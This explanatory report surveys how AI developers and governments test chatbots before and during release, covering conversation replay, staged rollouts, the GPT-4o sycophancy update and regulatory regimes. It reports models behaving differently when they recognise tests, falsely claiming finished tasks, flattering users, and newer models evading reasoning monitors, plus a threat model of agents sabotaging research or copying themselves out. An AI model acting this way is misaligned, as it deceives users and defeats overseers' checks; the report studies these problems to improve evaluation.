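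Some errors were also consistent across models. Replay forecast harassment rates per 100,000 turns of 38.6 for GPT-5.1 (the actual rate was 70.4), 29.2 for GPT-5.2 (actual 56.0) and 36.5 for GPT-5.4 (actual 63.4). Each forecast was a little over half the actual rate, so a developer could have learned to multiply the forecasts by about 1.8. That correction might no longer apply to the repaired software. If it did, the GPT-5.6 card's replay forecast of 8.6 would imply an actual rate of about 16.

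The effect of conversations changing over time may be harder to remove. Using only the newest openings could help, since they should resemble the traffic the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues sampled from a longer period, which gives more variety and protects against seasonal changes, but later concluded that recent openings might have been better.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

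Replay was also meant to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work.

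| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The conventional tests were recognizable by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. The 26.8% figure pools 15 tests of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own goals, and nearly all of it comes from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. Several of the other tests produced no such statements.

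These figures are good evidence that replay lacks the usual signs of a test. They don't prove that a model could never tell replay from real use, because the copy judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to look for subtle flaws in a replay. The measures based on written reasoning also miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models they studied did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.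 An agent might, for example, ignore a warning because it assumes that the test rewards finishing the job. Conventional tests can therefore overstate a harm as well as understate it, and a developer can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that its real behaviour will be worse.

### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is much harder for agents, because their next step depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls in one task to read files, run programs and send requests over a network. By the time of the replay, the files will have changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous, since it could leak data or delete files during the test.

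Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model play the part of the tools. When the candidate model asks to open a file, the simulator writes what the computer would have returned. The simulator had four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical request can get the identical result, including any error message;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely;
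- a searchable collection of earlier tool requests and the responses to them;
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% that guessing would give.

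The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had improved the instructions for each in turn over eight rounds. A stronger model might still detect flaws that this judge missed. The original conversation is also a less useful guide when the candidate model takes a very different route through the task. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Using the same method, the researchers predicted that its successor, GPT-5.5, would be more misaligned in most categories.

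OpenAI has kept using the method. Its card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Graders for misaligned behaviour often rely on that reasoning to detect an intention to deceive, so the drop in flags could be partly due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

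This problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, lists among the card's main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation as one of the company's current methods, along with monitoring during training and internal use.

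### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside testers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll examined whether a public collection called WildChat could be used instead. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers had recent models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the harm rates with those from real traffic.

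WildChat was a rough but usable guide. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Its estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying its conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in public use. The conversations predate that model by more than a year, so replay can reveal a failure that is absent from the original replies.

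The errors were much larger for six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader made estimates only slightly worse on average, but about three times worse for replies that present uncertain information as certain.

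Because WildChat is public, testers can also use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned content. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

Common faults may explain this agreement, but behaviour in ordinary chats could also reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If models have improved over time, almost any two reasonable tests would also rank them similarly. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, since OpenAI made it. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so the check does little to rule out a shared preference.

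### What a replay misses

Replay can't reliably find harms that are too rare for the sample size. At OpenAI's stated floor of one case in 200,000 messages, a replay of 200,000 openings would contain one case on average and none at all 37% of the time. An unfamiliar kind of failure would have to be more common than that to be detected. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does, but they have not yet tested this.

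Replaying conversations also can't measure a harm that nobody grades. None of the 20 categories covers disclosure of personal details, wrong doses, or other bad medical advice outside mental health and self-harm. A developer could add a grader for medical advice fairly easily, but privacy leaks are harder to measure because OpenAI removes identifying information from conversations before replaying them. A question about a named engineer's phone number might therefore reach the candidate model without the name that would have triggered the leak.

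Old conversations contain few examples of new uses. If a developer gives its chatbot access to medical records on the day it releases a new model, the previous month's traffic will include no questions that depend on those records. Williams and colleagues studied four releases, none of which involved a change of that size, and they warn against assuming their forecasts would remain accurate after one.

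Replay also doesn't cover long interactions, because the candidate model writes only one reply to each opening. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the graders labelled only the final turn, so that result doesn't apply to harm that builds up over many replies. Conversations with simulated users can reveal such harm, but they don't show how often it occurs in public use.

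When an agent works for long periods, a harmful outcome may depend on a sequence of permitted actions. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a long-running model after incidents that its existing tests had not predicted. It then built new tests from those incidents, on the principle that a test should last as long as the real work. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in use.

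## Releasing a model in stages

Replay shows what a new model would write but not how people would respond, and some failures appear only once people use the model. In a staged release, a developer gives the model to successively larger groups and can stop the release when a problem has affected thousands of people rather than hundreds of millions.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, an early use of this approach. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so each stage made a more powerful model available but didn't widen who had access. OpenAI also didn't control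 the pace alone, because two university graduates released their own model of the full size in August.

### From staff to the public

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes deployment inside the developer's company from deployment to private customers and to the public. Chatbot developers may divide the process further, into roughly five stages, though a model can skip some and the order varies.

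Staff are usually the first to use a new model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), experienced model designers do "vibe checks" before each launch, spending a lot of time talking to the new model and judging whether its manner seems right. Staff also use new models for their own work, which can reveal what an agent does over a long task. A serious incident at this stage should stop the release, much as OpenAI paused its long-running model. But there are few employees, and they are unlikely to ask an unreleased model about an overdose.

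Invited testers try an early version and report what they find. Engineers learn more from testers' written complaints than from ratings, and repeated reports of the same fault are a good reason to hold the model back. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, though, so they may not resemble the users most at risk.

Next, the developer can run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small random share of ordinary users and comparing them with users who still have the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond normal variation is probably due to the model. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes an automated version called a canary release (unrelated to the canary strings in privacy tests). Software gradually raises the share of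 users who get the new model and restores the old one if it detects a trigger, such as a data-leak alert or abnormal tool use.

Developers give vetted customers early access when the main worry is misuse. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because it was unsure how the model might behave in combination with other tools (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

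Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government order that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later it restored Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). During a limited release like this, developers can measure whether customers find ways around the safeguards and what the model can do with professional tools. They will learn little about whether the model gives wrong doses for children, because security companies don't ask about children's doses.

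At the last stage everyone has access, and the developer relies on monitoring. The developer can still withdraw the model, but any harm it finds is already happening at full scale.

### What a small release can detect

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to stages of increasing size, assuming each person has ten independent conversations.

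| People | Conversations | Chance of at least one harmful conversation | Average number of harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

At each stage, the developer learns about the harm only because it happens to somebody. If a stage is large enough to make at least one case almost certain, about ten people will get the dangerous advice on average.

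The harm also has to come to the developer's attention. A parent who gets the wrong dose may never realise it, and the person whose phone number a chatbot gives out isn't a user. If one case in 20 leads to a report, a million conversations will produce half a report on average, and the chance of getting at least one is 39%. The developer would need about six million conversations for a 95% chance of a report. Graders that read every conversation could find more cases, but they would also raise false alarms.

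A single case is a poor reason to stop a release if the developer has already accepted some risk. If it tolerates one case per 100,000 conversations, stopping at the first case in that many conversations would reject a model exactly at that limit 63% of the time. Stopping at the fourth case would cut that to about 2%, but a model with five times the tolerated rate would pass 27% of the time. With a million conversations and a cutoff of 20 cases, both error rates would fall below 1%. Setting the cutoff in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

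A small stage helps mostly by limiting the harm that occurs while the developer investigates a problem. For example, suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day at full release, and 100 of them are harmful. If the developer notices the pattern after ten cases and then needs three days to confirm it and restore the old model, about 300 more harmful conversations would occur in those three days. A smaller stage would reduce that number roughly in proportion to its share of conversations.

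| Share of conversations with the new model | Time until ten cases | Cases during the next three days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 300 | 310 |
| 10% | 1 day | 30 | 40 |
| 1% | 10 days | 3 | 13 |

The first ten cases occur in every row, and a small stage only spreads them over a longer time. The small stage prevents nearly all the later cases, but the developer has to wait ten days, which is a long time for a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks.

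Before this, hospitals sometimes run a silent shadow trial, in which the system processes real cases as they arrive but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) lists these trials along with clinical pilots and staged rollouts. Like replay, a shadow trial can reveal a wrong dose but not whether a nurse would have caught it. A pilot can show whether nurses catch such errors, and it also gives people time to learn how to use the system.

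### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a staged release is an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

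The results of the fixed tests generally looked good too, including those of the model's behaviour. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

OpenAI has said that some expert testers found HH's behaviour slightly off, and that some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But according to employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from its own staff and released the update because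 the users in the A/B test liked it.

The A/B test was a weak check on sycophancy because it measured users' approval, and the update had added a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained this way would probably do well in the test, and OpenAI later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also found that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

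A larger A/B test would not have fixed this. Suppose 100,000 people try each version, and the new one seriously harms ten of them. If all ten give a thumbs-down that they would not otherwise have given, the approval rate falls by 0.01 percentage points, while the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 0.4 points. The drop could be even smaller, because a user whose delusion the model has just confirmed may well give it a thumbs-up.

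OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. A slower rollout might have kept the update from reaching most users, but only if OpenAI had acted on complaints from a small group even though that group's ratings were good.

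A rollback can only make users as safe as they were with the earlier version, and the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic as well. Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody has established how many of these cases the sycophantic updates caused, and HH was in use for only a few days.

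OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if A/B results are good.
- Hands-on testers' judgements count for more in the decision.
- Some models go through an opt-in "alpha" phase with volunteers.
- Tests before a launch include sycophancy.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

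In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, so it's hard to tell how many good updates it would hold back by always deferring to them.

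A better use of the A/B test is to grade the replies themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests of the main GPT-5 model, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same kind of grader produced these figures, they may share some of the weakness of the thumbs-up ratings.

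### The comparison with drug trials

Drug developers have long released new products to a few people at a time. Phase I trials check safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II trials look for signs of benefit, and Phase III trials compare the drug with an alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients. Phase IV studies follow the drug after approval.

Researchers have proposed similar sequences for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Glioma Imaging* (2019) adapted the four phases to software that reads scans of brain tumours, and noted that most such systems had only reached accuracy tests on new data. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) did the same for AI tools in cybersecurity. Samuel Hill, in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, proposes a public register called AI ClinicalTrials.gov. Companies would have to register new AI products and major updates, and assess their psychological,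 ethical and social effects before release. Small pilots and simulations could replace long trials, but high-risk systems would have to meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The arithmetic is the same for drug trials and model tests. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three only lets us conclude, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about one in 1,000. Rarer side effects become apparent after approval, when many more people take the drug.

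Developers could also measure what happens to users, as drug trials do for patients. In the Phase III trials proposed for brain-scan software, doctors use the software in practice and researchers can record what happens to the patients. The GPT-4o test measured whether users liked the model and came back. An addictive product would do well on both measures even if it harmed people.

Frequent updates are harder to fit into a trial process like the one used for drugs. A drug's formula stays the same after its trials, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. A Phase III trial would often last longer than the version it was testing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let developers update a medical AI system during a trial while monitoring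 it continuously. Where a full randomised trial isn't feasible, the paper recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed in advance.

Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, while people use a chatbot for whatever occurs to them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI observed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Even a sound trial completed in 2024 could have included too few of these conversations. Drug trials also don't have to account for jailbreakers, who deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards.

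Consent is another difference. Patients in a drug trial learn about the risks and agree to take part. A chatbot can harm people who never used it, like the Spanish engineer whose number went to pharmacy customers, and developers cannot ask these people for consent beforehand.

A hosted chatbot is easier to recall than a drug. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everybody in about a day. Withdrawing a model can still upset people who rely on it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it daily, and many of them protested. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people.

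Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) therefore recommends that developers first offer the model through a service they control, so that they can see how people misuse it and fix the problems they find before publishing the weights. GPT-2's staged release could not work this way, because each stage published another set of weights that could not be recalled.

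### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to observe people using AI applications without a public release. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme combines fixed prompts and red teaming with field testing, in which people use an application for an ordinary task. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA is not a certification scheme, so an application cannot pass or fail.

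*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications planned trips, suggested meals or discussed television series without giving away the plot. NIST (2025) chose spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information, so testers could try to extract forbidden content without handling anybody's real secrets. An application also broke the rules if it withheld information that it was allowed to give.

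*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 members of the public enrolled in the red-teaming part of the pilot. Trained annotators then read 508 conversations from the pilot. In their first round of judgements, they recorded 185 rule violations and 445 cases without one, and couldn't decide in 111. In a smaller set of judgements that NIST labels calibrated, they found violations in 49 of 267 (18%). These figures include deliberate attacks, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

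NIST published example scores for three applications. The scores combine the annotators' judgements with testers' answers to questionnaires, on a scale from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk).

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The meal planner did worst with fixed prompts and best with ordinary users, while the opposite was true of the television guide. A developer who ran only one kind of test could have misjudged either application. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest three explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the model may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask when planning meals.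 They also warn that the high score comes from a small sample. The scores have no margins of error, and NIST advises against comparing one application with another.

The pilot was far too small to find rare harms. The example scores come from 196 conversations, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. If 19 people each use an application once and nothing goes wrong, the failure rate could still be about 15%. NIST also used medians to summarise some of the field-test results, and a median can hide any problem that affects fewer than half of the testers. ARIA can, however, show how results from the three kinds of test differ. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for organisations that want to plan such evaluations themselves.

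Participants in another ARIA exercise, held at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

### Risks before the public release

All these schemes treat public release as the start of the danger. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that testing powerful models just before release is too late to prevent some harms. Thieves could steal the weights as soon as they exist. Employees could misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. An AI agent with goals its developers didn't intend could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers while staff are using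 it, or during training.

One reply is that developers can add earlier checks, which METR also asks for. It wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. METR thinks tests before public release are probably necessary too, but objects to relying on them alone. A developer that accepts this would treat giving its own staff access as a release, testing the model beforehand and monitoring what it does on company systems.

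Earlier tests help less against theft. A company can end internal use of a model that fails a test, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them, so it needs strong security before training starts. METR's objection matters much less for harms such as a wrong dose or a leaked phone number, because few people encounter them until the public has the model.

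## Tests by governments and outside evaluators

Developers usually choose, run and grade the tests of their own models, and they decide which results to publish. Governments have begun to set rules for this testing and to do some of it themselves. The rules differ in legal force and in the harms they cover. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | Legal force | Who tests before release | Main concerns |
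|---|---|---|---|
| China | Recommended standard that supports compulsory registration | Developer and regulators | Political content and discrimination, with a few questions on privacy and health |
| European Union | Binding duties, with a voluntary code on how to meet them | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| California | Binding duty to disclose | Developer | Catastrophic risks |
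| US federal government | Voluntary commitments | Developer, and government testers by agreement | Mostly national security |
| Britain | Voluntary access for government testers | Developer and AISI | Dangerous capabilities and misuse |

Only the Chinese rules include numerical pass marks, so it is possible to calculate what a pass says about rare harms.

### China's question banks

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, applies to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including public chatbots. The standard is recommended, not legally binding. But developers must register such services before offering them to the public, and the standard sets out what evidence to prepare. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, suggested that the standard might become binding in practice.

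The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. For each risk, the developer has to write a minimum number of test questions.

| Category | Risks | Questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
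| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Harm to health, invasion of privacy, misuse of personal information |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in medical or counselling services |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must have at least 2,000, so the developer decides how to distribute the other 870. There are also two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The sample sizes and pass marks are the same in the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), and in CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

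| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. People grade the answers to one sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software such as keyword lists or classifiers grades another. In each sample, at least 90% of the model's raw answers, before any outside filtering, must be acceptable. The questions the model has to answer cover subjects such as China's political system and history, gender, and health, so it can't pass by refusing everything sensitive.

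Developers have to update their question banks at least once a month. They write the questions themselves, so 90% on one company's bank may be harder to reach than 95% on another's.

### What a pass says about rare harms

A model passes the main test if it gives no more than 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. If each answer is an independent draw, its chance of passing depends on its true failure rate as follows:

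| True failure rate | Average failures in 1,000 answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120 | 3% |
| 10% | 100 | 53% |
| 8% | 80 | 99% |
| 1% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | Almost 100% |

The test is good at distinguishing a model that fails 8% of the time from one that fails 12%. It can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 100 from one in 100,000, because a model with either rate would almost certainly pass.

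A model that just passes the 1,000-question test, with 100 failures, could have a true failure rate as high as about 11.7% (the 95% upper bound). On the refusal test, a model that answers 15 of 300 questions it should refuse has an upper bound of about 7.6%. Even with no failures on 1,000 questions, the bound would be about 300 per 100,000, by the rule of three. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 replies, testers would need about 300,000 replies without a failure, all to prompts drawn from ordinary use.

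The overall score can also hide a complete failure on a subject. Suppose a developer writes the minimum of 20 questions each on harm to health, privacy and personal information. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about 30 of these 60 questions. A model that failed all of them and answered everything else acceptably would score about 97%.

Regulators can demand more than the standard requires. According to Bit Wise, the authorities test models themselves before approving them, and provincial offices often expect higher scores. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. These stricter tests should catch more models with common failures, but 10,000 questions are far too few to measure a rate of one in 100,000. Bit Wise also noted that the draft standard's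 tests did not require red teaming. The final version still relies on banks of questions.

### What else the standard is for

The standard is meant mainly to set a minimum level of safety and support registration, rather than to find rare failures. Its allocation of questions suggests that political content has priority. Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for the political and discrimination risks and update it weekly.

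Several requirements concern the service more than the model. Developers must accept complaints, employ staff to monitor the service and let users opt out of having their messages used for training. If a service is suitable for children, parents must be able to limit how long their children use it.

For privacy, the rules on training data may matter more than the 20 questions. Developers need a person's consent, or another legal basis, before they train on that person's information. In the suggested check, assessors draw at least 4,000 items at random from the training data and look for personal information that lacks such a basis. If they find none, the upper bound on the share of such items is 0.075%. In a training set of a billion documents, up to 750,000 could still contain such information, including phone numbers that the model might memorise.

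CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Developers have to repeat the assessment after important updates, but the standard doesn't define "important".

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places its strictest testing duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

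Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

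Developers can use a voluntary code to show how they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits those who sign it to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one, partly by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

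Under the Code, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them and sends them to the AI Office. The Code doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so a company can set a stricter limit for help with a nerve agent than for an offensive joke. Two companies could also reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

Signatories have to bring in qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

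To use the exception for comparable safety, a company has to show that the new model scores no higher than the older one on quick tests relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. This comparison makes sense for dangerous skills, such as planning a cyberattack, which a model is unlikely to have if it does badly on related tasks. It would work poorly for rare failures, because two models could get identical scores on a few hundred prompts even if one fails ten times as often in public use.

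### How the EU enforces its rules

The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, require safeguards, and make a company restrict or withdraw a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

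In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical talks with companies its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

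The office has few people to check the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. The office will therefore probably have to rely heavily on developers' own reports and on outside evaluators. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises it.

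### Disclosure in California and voluntary commitments in Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Government bodies can then check companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

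SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any. Part of its definition of a catastrophic risk is that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot recommended wrong doses in 60 separate conversations and 60 children died, the deaths would probably not qualify, though a chatbot is more likely to cause harm this way than in a single incident.

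The federal government relies on a voluntary testing framework from August 2026 and on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

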